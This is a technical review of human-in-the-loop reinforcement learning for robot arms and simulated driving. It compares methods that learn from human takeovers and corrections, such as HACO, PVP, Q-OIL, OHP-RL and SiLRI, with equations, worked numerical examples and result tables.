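A rule based on recent progress predicted takeovers in held-out data better than a rule based on the quality of the current action, but neither was very accurate. The progress rule caught 61% of the takeover steps, and 17.5% of its alarms were right. The action rule caught 45%, and 11% of its alarms were right. The fitted progress rule treats progress as stalled only when the value has fallen by more than 0.158 within nine steps, so it responds more to setbacks than to a lack of progress.

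The corrections were of mixed quality. Depending on the participant, the human's action had a higher reference value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The figure would be about 50% if the two were equally good on average. Teegavarapu and colleagues also estimated how many steps the task would take after each action, relative to the reference policy's choice. The average ratio was 3.16 for interventions and 1.91 for full demonstrations. At a ratio of 3.16, a task that would take 20 more steps after the reference policy's choice would take about 63. In 30.1% of the intervention segments, the robot ended up further from completing the task.

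These figures depend on a learned critic, which can also make extrapolation errors. If the reference policy always grasps an object from the left, its critic has little data on grasps from the right and may underrate a person who prefers them. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people and the final learned policies sometimes solved a task in different ways, both with success rates of about 70% to 80%. The reference values also measure speed. A person who moves slowly to avoid bumping into something gets a poor score because the reward has no term for bumps.

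Participants took over when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If they were instructed to do so, that would partly explain the finding about stalled progress. The simulated tasks also posed no danger, so participants lacked some of the reasons a safety driver has to take over.

### Learning values from takeovers alone

In driving, people do take over to prevent crashes, and two methods from overlapping research groups learn to drive from these takeovers without any task reward. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, call their method HACO. Let a_h be the human's action, a_π the action the policy proposed, and I a marker that is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. HACO trains its critic to minimise

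$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - Q(s,\hat a)\big)^2 + I\,\big(Q(s,a_\pi) - Q(s,a_h)\big)\Big]$$

where â is the action the car carried out. The second term lowers the value of the rejected action and raises the value of the human's. The target y in the first term is the usual discounted value of the next state, without a reward but with a small bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. It carries the values from takeovers back to earlier states.

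A policy that simply maximised this Q would exploit the human. The values describe the human and the policy driving together, and in that partnership, heading for the edge of the road is a good way to get a high-value human action. Li and colleagues therefore add a cost at the first step of each takeover:

$$C(s,a_\pi) = 1 - \cos(a_\pi, a_h)$$

An action here combines steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if the policy's action points in the same direction as the human's, and 2 if it points the opposite way. A second critic, Q^int, estimates the total future cost, and the policy maximises Q − Q^int plus the term for variety.

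The cost has to depend on both the policy's action and the driver's because people react late. By the time the driver takes over, the policy may already be braking, and a fixed cost would penalise it for braking. When Li and colleagues tried a fixed cost of 1, the trained car never left its starting point. When they removed the cost, it drove straight towards the edge of the road. Neither policy completed a test run.

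The full HACO method learned for 30,000 steps, about 50 minutes, with the human driving for 28% of them. It had about 30 *safety violations*, meaning collisions with vehicles or obstacles. SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was trained with a penalty for collisions and had about 2,768 violations in a million steps. Most of this difference comes from the length of training, since the rates per thousand steps were about 1.0 for HACO and 2.8 for SAC. The finished policies were similarly safe, with 0.79 violations per test run for HACO and 0.73 for SAC, and both completed just over 80% of runs. The smaller total still matters a great deal to someone who has to sit in the car during training.

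HACO's trained policy was also too timid, driving slowly and giving way too often at junctions. People usually slow a car down to rescue it. Braking was the right guidance in those emergencies, but the policy misapplied it to ordinary traffic.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, simplify the idea. Proxy Value Propagation, or PVP, gives both actions in a takeover a fixed value, +1 for the human's and −1 for the policy's:

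$$J_{\text{PV}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[I\,\big(|Q(s,a_h) - 1|^2 + |Q(s,a_\pi) + 1|^2\big)\Big]$$

It then passes these values on to other steps, including those the policy drove alone, with a temporal-difference loss that contains no reward:

$$J_{\text{TD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big|^2$$

If the human's action in some state has the value +1 and γ is 0.9, a step leading to that state gets a target of 0.9 and the step before it 0.81. For continuous actions such as steering, the target uses the value of the policy's own action instead of the maximum over all actions. As long as the policy would still choose the rejected action in the next state, the earlier step gets a target of about −0.9. The target becomes positive once the policy has learned the correction.

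A superficially similar method, which gave a reward of +1 for each human-controlled step, failed completely in an early experiment. The policy kept misbehaving because this kept the human in control and so earned more reward. Ordinary Q-learning can't apply a matching reward of −1 to the rejected action, because the car never carried out that action and the next state is unknown. PVP uses fixed values, so it can lower the rejected action's value without knowing the next state.

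Peng and colleagues compared the methods in the same simulator, with a person using a keyboard. The last row shows PVP without the temporal-difference loss.

| Method | Share of steps driven by the human | Crashes in training | Crashes per test run | Test runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 76% | 56 | 1.98 | 4.5% |
| HACO | 48% | 130 | 1.65 | 13.9% |
| PVP | 37% | 77 | 0.90 | 85.7% |
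| PVP, values not passed on | 34% | 70 | 1.28 | 22.0% |

Propagating the values made most of the difference to the final policy, but not to the number of crashes during training. HG-DAgger had fewer training crashes than PVP, but the human did most of the driving under HG-DAgger.

HACO's result is hard to reconcile with its original test, where it completed 83% of runs after fewer steps. The original driver used a steering wheel rather than a keyboard, and Peng and colleagues give no spread for HACO, so the device, the person or chance could explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a good result with one human driver is weak evidence of how well the method will work with another.

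PVP also treats the absence of a takeover as agreement with the policy. Peng and colleagues state that this requires the human to stay attentive throughout training and always demonstrate good actions. They found that poor human driving damages learning.

### Copying a correction into predicted states

PVP can learn a state's value only after the policy has visited that state. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) instead applies a correction to states that the policy was about to reach. Every ten steps, or once a second, the system predicts where the car will go if it repeats its current action, and draws the path on the screen. If the path ends in a crash, the human takes over early enough to prevent it, so the data contain no examples of what to do closer to the danger.

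The method fills this gap with copies. It takes the state s where the human intervened and the next L predicted states, and stores the same preference for each: the human's action a_h over the policy's action a_π. The policy then trains on these pairs with

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde s) - \beta \log \pi(a_\pi \mid \tilde s)\big)\Big]$$

where s̃ is a real or predicted state and β, set to 0.1, is a constant that scales the comparison. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β log π in place of the reward model's score. A behaviour-cloning loss on the human's real actions is added with equal weight.

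Suppose the operator lifts the gripper when the mug is 4 centimetres from the edge of the shelf, where the policy would have moved 1 centimetre forward. With L = 4, the method stores "lift rather than move forward" for the real state and for predicted states at 3, 2, 1 and 0 centimetres. That label is almost certainly still right at 3 centimetres. At 0 centimetres it is a guess about a situation nobody saw, in which the mug is touching the shelf and a careful person would pull it back before lifting.

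Cai and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound. With J now standing for expected total reward, and for a small enough β,

$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi) = O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}\big)$$

The term δ_dist measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the policy visits when driving alone. A larger L reduces it by adding states that the policy is heading for. The term δ_pref measures how much the stored pairs differ from what the human and the policy would really have done in those states, and it grows with L. The term ε is the error left over from training. The bound implies that a middle value of L should work best, but an engineer can't use it to find that value, since δ_pref depends on human actions that nobody recorded.

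Cai and colleagues found the best horizon by testing. In the driving simulator it was 4 steps, or 0.4 seconds, and lengthening it further eventually reduced the success rate. With real people supervising for 10,000 steps, the trained policy completed 76% of test runs, compared with 46% for PVP and 11% for HACO. The human drove for 29% of the training steps, compared with 49% for PVP and 63% for HACO. This comparison does not include crashes during training. All the experiments were simulated, and the method assumes that the human's corrections are optimal.

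In a further experiment, a trained program took the place of the human. The full method completed 81% of runs, compared with 42% without the preference loss and 36% when the policy simply imitated the copied action in the predicted states. The copied action was evidently too inaccurate to use as a target, but it was still useful as the better of two options.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids guessed labels. The operator wears a headset that shows a real robot arm's planned motion for the next 1.5 seconds. During a takeover, the policy keeps proposing motions, but the robot doesn't carry them out. The system pairs each rejected proposal with the motion the robot made from the same position. When the operator hands back control, the last proposal shown counts as accepted. Every label therefore belongs to a state the robot reached, but the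 states that the operator prevented get no labels.

With the same correction data, training on these pairs did better than imitation on three of four tasks and equally well on the fourth. The success rate for folding a towel rose from 40% to 68%, with 25 trials each. But the preference method was very sensitive to when people intervened. Jiang and colleagues also collected corrections without the preview, many of which began only after an error. When they mixed the two kinds, towel-folding success fell to 20%, lower than with either kind alone, while plain imitation improved with the mixture.

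Late corrections often start by retreating from the error, so the policy may learn to prefer retreating when it should continue. This can't be the whole explanation, because the preference method did better with late corrections alone than with the mixture.

### A bonus that does not travel backwards

Teegavarapu and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the mixed quality of human corrections. Q-OIL adds a small bonus b to the reward for every step where the human acted, so that the policy tries similar actions, and uses the task reward to learn which of them work.

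With an ordinary critic this would repeat the failure that Peng and colleagues saw with a reward of +1. Q-OIL prevents it by training two critics. The *task critic* Q_TD learns from the task reward alone:

$$Q_{\text{TD}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{TD}}(s',a')$$

The *optimistic critic* Q_Opt adds the bonus, but takes the value of the next state from the task critic:

$$Q_{\text{Opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b\,I + \gamma\, Q_{\text{TD}}(s',a')$$

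In both cases, a′ is an action the policy chooses in s′. The policy maximises Q_Opt, and a weak behaviour-cloning term (weight about 0.1) pulls it towards the human's actions.

The following example has three steps, with γ = 0.9 and a deliberately large bonus of 0.2. The policy lets the mug drift towards the edge of the shelf and gets stuck there, and then the human lifts the gripper. These steps earn no task reward, and the state after the lift has a task value of 0.50. The policy has already learned to lift the gripper in that position, so the targets use that action.

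| Step | One critic with bonus | Task critic | Optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy drifts towards the edge | 0.527 | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| 2. Policy gets stuck | 0.585 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 3. Human lifts the gripper | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.650 |

With one critic, the lift is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.65. This makes the target for getting stuck 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, and the target for drifting 0.9 × 0.585 = 0.527. Suppose the policy could also take a clean route at step 1, worth 0.50 and needing no help. With one critic, drifting has a higher value than the clean route. With two critics, the lift still gets its full bonus, but drifting is worth only 0.365, so the policy takes the clean route.

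The optimistic critic's target can exceed the task critic's by at most b. With a single critic, bonuses can add up over many steps to as much as b/(1 − γ). Teegavarapu and colleagues used b = 0.025 and γ = 0.99 in their simulations, which gives a limit of 2.5, compared with a reward of 1 for completing the task. In a small grid world, a single critic spread the bonus over every visited square, and the policy got stuck on the way to the goal. In simulated robot tasks, success with two critics stayed stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, while success with one critic fell as the bonus grew.

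The separation applies only to the targets. Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus still reaches some states where nobody intervened, because the network generalises between similar states.

They also argue that the bonus fades by itself, because human steps make up a shrinking share of the training data as people intervene less. The behaviour-cloning term does not fade this way, since it keeps its weight and draws on a separate store of human actions. Even the bonus may not fade much in short training runs. When Q-OIL fine-tuned a two-armed robot to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the human was in control for 18% of the training steps.

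### Optimism as a rival to caution

If the reference values are right, about 30% to 48% of human corrections were no better than what the robot was about to do. HACO and PVP would still have raised the value of the human's action and lowered the value of the robot's in each case. Because they train without task reward, no later evidence from the task would correct the mistake. A small bonus does less damage when the human is wrong. It can change the policy's choice only between actions with similar values, and when the robot tries a poor suggestion, the task critic learns that it was poor.

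Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL had the highest success rates. Its advantage depended on the quality of the corrections. When Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced the human with programs of different skill, HG-DAgger was competitive with Q-OIL if the program was a perfect expert, and Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest programs. On a real robot arm with one human supervisor, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the other methods'. On the backpack task, it succeeded in 50% of 30 trials. The same method without the bonus never succeeded, although the supervisor intervened more.

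All of this evidence concerns how quickly the robots learned. Teegavarapu and colleagues counted successes and human effort, not collisions or damage, so the results don't show whether trying uncertain corrections does more harm than a cautious method would. Trying a doubtful action wastes a few seconds when the task is moving a pen on a table, but it may cause a crash in a car. Optimism also needs a task reward that can reveal a bad suggestion, and a reward given only for completion often can't.

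A system could use both approaches. Q-OIL is optimistic about actions that a person has taken, whereas conservative methods mostly lower the values of actions missing from the data. Q-OIL's bonus doesn't stop the task critic from overrating an action that nobody has tried, so a conservative method could still help. *ROVE* takes a similar approach on its humanoid robot. Its critic gives more weight to the better outcomes in the records but doesn't estimate values for actions outside them. Over three rounds of practice and correction, the robot's success rate at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80%.

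Q-OIL applies the same bonus to every takeover, whether the operator prevented a collision or got impatient with a slow gripper. *OHP-RL* learns a weight that varies the strength of human guidance from state to state.

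## A learned gate that sets the strength of human guidance

In the simplest of three tests of OHP-RL, a robot arm has to press a bell from above, because a push from the side tips the bell over. The reward depends only on completing the task, not on the direction of approach. An operator who sees the gripper drifting towards the side of the bell takes over and moves it back above the button. Mo and colleagues report that a policy trained without this preference signal favoured quick contact and often moved sideways close to the bell. The robot can find its way without help until the last few centimetres, where the correction matters most.

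OHP-RL trains three networks together: the policy, a critic and the supervision gate β(s), which sets how strongly the operator's corrections influence the policy in each state. After training, the robot uses only the policy.

### Two buffers and a rejected action

Steps that the policy takes by itself go into one replay buffer, the *online buffer*, and steps on which the operator takes over go into another, the *preference buffer*. For each state, the preference buffer stores the human's action a_h and the policy's rejected proposal a_π. Before training starts, Mo and colleagues put a few successful demonstrations into the preference buffer and some nearly random movements into the online buffer. If there is no trained policy yet, a randomly drawn action serves as the rejected proposal.

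Each of the critic's training batches takes half its steps from each buffer, much as in HIL-SERL. The critic learns from the task reward and uses only actions that the robot carried out, so its update excludes the rejected action. Unlike PVP and HACO, OHP-RL applies the operator's comparison directly to the policy and leaves the critic as an estimate of task success.

OHP-RL's algorithm also keeps takeover steps out of the online buffer, unlike HIL-SERL and SiLRI, which turns out to matter for the gate.

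### How the gate gets its value

For each state in the preference buffer, OHP-RL draws a new action ã from the current policy and compares its value with that of the human's action:

$$A(s) = Q(s,a_h) - Q(s,\tilde a), \qquad \beta_{\text{target}}(s) = \sigma\big(A(s)\big)$$

σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose the gripper is beside the bell, and the critic assigns a value of 0.75 to the operator's correction and 0.35 to the policy's current choice. The advantage A is then 0.4, and the gate's target is 0.60.

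The comparison uses a new action because the stored proposal may be an hour old, and the policy may have stopped making that mistake. As the policy's actions become closer in quality to the human's, A shrinks and so does the target. An older method, from *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), made the same kind of comparison but switched imitation off completely when the critic rated the policy's action higher than the human's.

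A target of this kind exists only where someone took over. For the rest, Mo and colleagues add a conservative penalty that pulls the gate towards zero at states from the online buffer. Taken together, the gate network minimises

$$L_{\text{gate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\big(\beta(s) - \beta_{\text{target}}(s)\big)^2\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_{\text{online}}}\big[\beta(s)^2\big]$$

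The paper contains no worked numbers, but the equation determines where the gate settles if the network can give each state its own value. Let p be the share of the preference buffer that a state makes up, and o its share of the online buffer. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta^*(s) = \frac{p}{p+o}\,\beta_{\text{target}}(s)$$

With a target of 0.60 and equal shares, the gate settles at 0.30. If the state is nine times as common in the online buffer, the gate settles at 0.06.

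The gate compares a region's share of each buffer, not the number of visits to it. Suppose the preference buffer holds 2,000 steps and the online buffer 20,000, and each contains 100 steps from the region beside the bell. That region makes up 5% of the first buffer and 0.5% of the second, so the gate there is still about 0.55. The robot would have to spend 1,000 steps in the region unaided before the gate fell to 0.30.

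A state in which the operator always takes over never enters the online buffer, so the gate keeps its full target. If OHP-RL copied takeovers into both buffers, the penalty would act on those states too. A state that the robot often passes through unaided gets a low gate, even if the one correction recorded there was excellent. The penalty therefore relies on the same assumption as PVP, that the policy needs no guidance when the operator doesn't take over, and it needs an equally attentive operator. If the operator looks away while the gripper hovers beside the bell, those steps go into the online buffer and weaken the guidance where it should be strong.

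### Why the target cannot close the gate

The task reward is 0 or 1 and arrives once, so true values lie between 0 and 1. Two such values can differ by at most 1 in either direction. The target is then at least σ(−1) = 0.27 and at most σ(1) = 0.73. Even if the critic were certain that the human's action would ruin the run and the policy's would complete it at once, the target would stay above a quarter. (The critic also includes a term that rewards variety in the policy's actions, which can move its values outside this range.)

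Realistic differences give an even narrower range. The table uses γ = 0.98, so a success ten steps away is worth 0.82 and one twenty steps away is worth 0.67. The last column uses a reward 10 times larger.

| Situation | Value of human's action | Value of policy's action | Gate target | Target if success pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's action leads to failure | 0.82 | 0 | 0.69 | above 0.99 |
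| Policy is ten steps slower | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Both are equally good | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Policy is ten steps faster | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The target separates danger from mere slowness, as the bell task requires, but it barely separates good corrections from poor ones. When the human's action is ten steps slower than the policy's, the target is still 86% of its value when the human's action is ten steps faster. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared human and robot actions and found that poor corrections are common, so much of the guidance will push the policy toward worse actions at nearly full strength. Either the penalty or the critic's influence on the policy has to limit this effect.

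The last column shows that the gate depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Zhao and colleagues gave SiLRI's robots a reward of 10 for a success and subtracted 0.05 for each step without one. An OHP-RL gate trained on that reward would open and close almost completely, even though the task would be the same. Engineers could choose how sharply the gate reacts by dividing the advantage by a constant before applying σ, but OHP-RL has no such constant.

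The method has an overall weight, λ, which multiplies the whole preference term. Mo and colleagues argue that the gate makes the method less sensitive to λ, but they report no runs with different values of it. Because the targets are confined to a range from 0.27 to 0.73, λ must still set much of the strength of the guidance.

### The push on the policy

The policy has two objectives. The first is ordinary reinforcement learning, which moves it towards actions that the critic rates highly. The second uses the stored pair:

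$$L_{\text{pref}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_h,a_\pi) \sim D_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert \tilde a - a_h\rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_\pi\rVert\big)\Big]$$

The loss falls when the policy's present action ã moves towards the human's action and away from the rejected one.

This example considers only sideways movement. The policy had proposed no sideways movement beside the bell, and the operator moved the gripper 2 centimetres to the left. The table shows the value of the expression in the inner brackets, before the gate scales it, for different actions of the current policy.

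| Current action | Distance to human's action | Distance to rejected action | Difference | Push towards the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm right | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 cm left | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 cm left | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 cm left | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Between the two stored actions, the push has a constant strength of 2, which a gate of 0.30 reduces to 0.6. Once the policy's action passes the human's, its distances from both stored actions grow at the same rate and the push stops. This term therefore does not pull an overshooting policy back to 2 centimetres, and the policy's behaviour beyond the human's action depends on the critic.

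The flat part on the other side is less desirable, because a policy that has drifted to 1 centimetre right gets no push from the preference loss, even though it is further from the operator's correction than the rejected action was. Only the critic can bring it back. With the arm's six action dimensions, the current action will rarely lie exactly on the line through the corrected and rejected actions, so some push usually remains, but it becomes weak when the current action is far from both. Mo and colleagues discuss neither property, but both follow from the formula.

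*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, a method built on HIL-SERL. PACT avoids the flat parts by including in its loss the squared distance between the policy's action and the human's, so the pull towards the human's action grows with that distance. This corrects large errors more strongly, but it also ties the policy more closely to whatever the operator happened to do.

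### How the penalty reaches the policy

Mo and colleagues introduce the gate to stop human guidance from spreading to states where nobody gave it. The penalty on the online buffer sets the gate close to zero at ordinary states, but these low values do not themselves stop the spread. The gate multiplies only the policy's preference loss, which they compute only on states from the preference buffer.

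The penalty affects the policy only because the gate is a network and gives similar states similar values. Lowering the gate for a gripper that is 4 centimetres above the bell and doing fine also lowers it for a gripper at 3 centimetres that the operator corrected. If the gate were a lookup table with a separate entry for every state, and no state appeared in both buffers, the penalty would have no effect on the policy, because it would set to zero only entries that the policy's training never reads. Mo and colleagues do not mention that the penalty works indirectly, through similar states, but this follows from their loss functions.

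The result may still be useful, because the penalty weakens corrections made in states that resemble ordinary ones. These corrections are the most likely to spread to ordinary states, since the policy network, like the gate network, treats similar states alike. But the two networks can differ in which states they treat as similar, and then the protection fails without the gate's values showing it. The penalty also weakens corrections near the boundary of a dangerous region, even those that would not have spread.

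A signal that applies directly to ordinary states, where nobody intervened, would need a different design. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a model of the robot's surroundings that also predicts the probability of a takeover, and gives this prediction to the policy as a measure of risk. The prediction is available in ordinary states, though it is subject to extrapolation error there.

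### Results on the robot arm

Mo and colleagues tested the method on a Franka robot arm with three cameras, and the operator intervened with a 3D mouse. Besides pressing the bell, the arm had to push a ball, whose path depends on friction and the exact point of contact, and move a sandbag, which changes shape in the gripper. An image classifier labelled each run as a success or failure. The table gives success rates, with average times in seconds in brackets, for the trained policies running without human help.

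| Method | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% (7.2) | 26% (10.6) | 12% (14.3) |
| HIL-SERL | 98% (2.8) | 36% (5.5) | 16% (7.4) |
| HACO | 0% | 6% (11.2) | 4% (16.2) |
| PVP, modified | 100% (2.4) | 32% (6.1) | 34% (9.6) |
| SiLRI | 100% (3.7) | 46% (4.5) | 66% (7.3) |
| OHP-RL | 100% (2.4) | 70% (6.3) | 68% (7.8) |

OHP-RL clearly beat every other method only on the ball task. Three methods pressed the bell every time, and OHP-RL and SiLRI were almost level on the sandbag. Mo and colleagues don't give the number of test runs, but all the percentages are even, which would fit 50 runs per task. OHP-RL would then have succeeded 35 times on the ball against SiLRI's 23, a gap that chance in the test runs alone would rarely produce, and 34 times on the sandbag against SiLRI's 33. The paper doesn't report how much the success rates vary when the training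 is repeated.

During training, OHP-RL learned the bell and ball tasks faster than the other methods, and the operator had to intervene less. On the sandbag task, some other methods matched its success rate for part of the time, but OHP-RL improved more steadily towards the end.

Some of the other methods were at a disadvantage. Mo and colleagues blame HACO's failure on its ignoring the task reward. They also changed PVP for these tasks so that it would distort the critic less, giving a target value only to the first step of each takeover and setting it low, at 0.1. HG-DAgger may have done poorly partly because it had to train a small network. In experiments for *PreferenceFlow* (2026), simply imitating takeovers raised the average success of a large pretrained robot model from 69% to 84.5% on four tasks that involved plugging in connectors. That model had less to learn from imitation because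 it already completed most runs.

This comparison includes no count of unsafe contacts. For the bell, Mo and colleagues show example paths in which the policy with preference guidance comes down from above and the one without it slides in from the side. But a run in which the gripper knocks the bell before pressing it would still count as a success. The arm's state included measured forces and torques, so the data for counting hard or sideways contacts should have been available. Li and colleagues published such a count for HACO. Without one, the claim that OHP-RL explores more safely rests on fewer takeovers and a few example paths. The tests were also run under training conditions, so they don't show whether the gate keeps guidance from spreading to unfamiliar situations.

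### Taking the gate apart

Three variants of OHP-RL on the bell task help to separate the contributions of its parts.

| Variant | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Gate fixed at 0.5 everywhere | 76% | 2.40 s |
| Gate trained towards a constant target of 0.5 | 100% | 3.05 s |
| No reinforcement learning objective for the policy | 34% | 7.05 s |
| Full OHP-RL | 100% | 2.44 s |

Training on preferences alone produced a poor policy, as one would expect. The loss has no preferred endpoint beyond the human's action, so without the critic nothing corrects an overshoot.

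The average gate value in the full method was close to 0.5. Mo and colleagues conclude that the gate's variation between states, not its average strength, raised the success rate from 76% to 100%. The variant with a constant target also pressed the bell every time, even though it doesn't compare the human's action with the policy's. Comparing the values of the two actions saved about 0.6 seconds per run, but it couldn't improve the success rate on this task because the variant without it already reached 100%.

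No variant removes only the online penalty from the full method, but the fixed gate is a near substitute, because a gate network trained towards 0.5 without the penalty would learn to output 0.5 for every state. In theory, then, the rise from 76% to 100% is the effect of adding the penalty to a constant target, which would make the conservative term the most valuable part of the gate on this task. However, the penalty also lowers the average strength of the guidance, and a fixed gate of 0.3 might have done just as well. Mo and colleagues did not test one, and one easy task is weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

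They also plotted the gate's values around the bell. With the full method, high values were concentrated close to the bell, where the gripper has to come straight down and a sideways approach is most likely to fail. With a constant target, high values spread over a much wider area. These results fit the calculated targets, which open the gate well beyond one half only for actions that lead to failure.

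Normally the operator moved the arm back close to a good path for the sandbag. In a second experiment, every takeover instead moved the arm away from danger into a safe region, which protected the robot but didn't bring the task closer to completion. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, and SiLRI's fell from 66% to 30%. During training, SiLRI's success rate stayed low for a long time, rose sharply and then fell again.

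Operators in a hurry often do this, so the result has practical value. Mo and colleagues attribute SiLRI's larger drop to its reliance on imitating the operator's actions. The gate can explain little of the difference, since a retreat that adds ten steps lowers its target only from 0.50 to 0.46 in the earlier example. The shape of the preference loss is a more likely cause. Its push never grows with distance, so the critic can outweigh it when the operator's action is far from anything useful. Testing this would require a version of OHP-RL with the same gate and an ordinary imitation loss.

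### When the critic is wrong

The gate compares the critic's value estimates for the human's action and the policy's new action. The estimate for the human's action is more reliable because the robot carried out that action and the critic was trained on the result. The robot may never have tried the policy's action in that state, and the critic may overvalue it. If so, the calculated advantage of the human's action is too low, and guidance weakens where the policy is about to exploit the critic's error.

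Liu and colleagues measured such errors in HIL-SERL's critic. They looked at successful runs in which a human took over, focusing on the stretch before the takeover when the robot was going wrong. On five real-robot tasks, the critic's value estimates for these actions exceeded the discounted reward the run later received by between 0.019 and 0.114. The true overestimate is probably larger, because the human's help contributed to that reward.

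PACT and OHP-RL's gate both compare the critic's values for the policy's action and the human's. When the critic values the policy's action more highly, OHP-RL relaxes the guidance, whereas PACT treats this as evidence that the critic is wrong and subtracts the difference from the value targets of the steps leading up to the takeover. Across the five tasks, PACT raised average success from HIL-SERL's 58.0% to 82.5% and cut the human's share of the steps from 47.1% to 32.3%.

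Neither interpretation can be right every time. PACT's assumes that the human's action was better, so PACT wrongly penalises the policy when it has become better than the human. PACT's critic underestimated values on all five tasks, by 0.042 to 0.152, and its error was larger than HIL-SERL's on four of them. The robots still succeeded more often, so undervaluing a mistake seems to have done less harm on these tasks than overvaluing one.

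OHP-RL's gate is fairly insensitive to errors of this size. The slope of σ is at most one quarter, so an error of 0.114 in the advantage changes the target by less than 0.03. This low sensitivity is a weakness when corrections are poor, because the gate stays half open, but it also keeps the gate half open when the critic underrates good corrections. Hard selection lacks this protection. In experiments for *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), it did worse than gradually reducing imitation, a result the paper attributes partly to the critic's early errors.

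*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) weights a machine teacher's advice by the critic's estimate of its advantage. It notes that the critic has little information before the first successful run, so the weighting behaves like plain imitation. In OHP-RL, if the critic valued all actions equally, the target would be 0.50 for every correction. The demonstrations in the preference buffer should shorten this phase because they give the critic examples of success from the start.

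*Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (2026) maps the values that HIL-SERL's critic learned and finds that they are high in a narrow corridor and near zero on either side, because operators had shown only the most direct paths. Operators tend to take over when the robot has left that corridor. If OHP-RL's critic learns the same pattern, both actions will often have values near zero when the gate has to tell them apart.

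### Long tasks and single numbers

Mo and colleagues list long tasks as a limitation. The robot has to act correctly over many uncertain steps, and when the only reward comes at the end, chance events in the real world disturb the value estimates. They also observed higher success rates on tasks where success was clearly visible to the cameras. A classifier provides the reward, so an ambiguous ending makes the reward less reliable.

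Discounting also makes it hard for the gate to tell which human corrections matter early in a long task. With γ = 0.98, a success 200 steps away is worth 0.018, so even if the human's action leads to that success and the policy's leads to certain failure, the target is only 0.504. The gate would hardly distinguish a rescue from an unnecessary correction, and the two would influence the policy almost equally. A larger γ helps, but at 0.99 the target is still only 0.53. Rewards for intermediate stages would shorten the delay between a decision and its reward, but they would have to be designed.

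A gate with one value per state also gives every part of a correction the same weight. Beside the bell, operators may agree closely on the sideways movement but vary a good deal in how fast they descend, and OHP-RL would scale both by the same number. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets the strength of guidance separately for each dimension of the action, according to how consistent the corrections are. SiLRI, OHP-RL's closest competitor on the sandbag, is built around consistency between people, which OHP-RL's gate does not use.

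## Constraints that tighten where people act consistently

Yinuo Zhao and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the actions in 20 demonstrations of picking up a decorative knot and hanging it on a small hook. The actions varied little while people picked the knot up, but a lot where the task needed precision, because the knot bends and the hook leaves little room for error. The team takes a small spread in the actions as a sign that the human is a reliable guide, and a large spread as a sign that reinforcement learning may find something better.

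SiLRI, a method from December 2025, limits how far the policy may deviate from the human's usual action in each state. The limit depends on how much the human's actions vary in that state, and a *Lagrange multiplier* enforces it.

### Putting a price on a violation

Suppose the operator normally carries the mug straight ahead, while the critic favours moving it 3 centimetres to the left. The policy may differ from the operator by at most 1 centimetre. Let x be the policy's sideways movement, and let (x − 3)² measure how far it falls short of what the critic wants. The task is to make (x − 3)² as small as possible while x² stays at or below 1. Lagrange's method replaces the hard limit with a price λ on exceeding it:

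$$L(x,\lambda) = (x-3)^2 + \lambda\,(x^2 - 1)$$

For any fixed λ, the best movement is x = 3/(1 + λ).

| Price λ | Best movement | x² − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 cm | 8 |
| 1 | 1.5 cm | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 cm | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 cm | −0.44 |

At a price of 2, the policy stops exactly at the limit. Nobody has to know this number in advance, because a procedure called dual ascent finds it. It raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the policy has room to spare:

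$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(x^2 - 1)\big)$$

With a step size α of 0.1, λ rises from 0 to 0.8, then to 0.98, and gradually approaches 2. With a step size of 0.5, it jumps straight to 4, and the policy then stays within 0.6 centimetres of the operator until λ has fallen.

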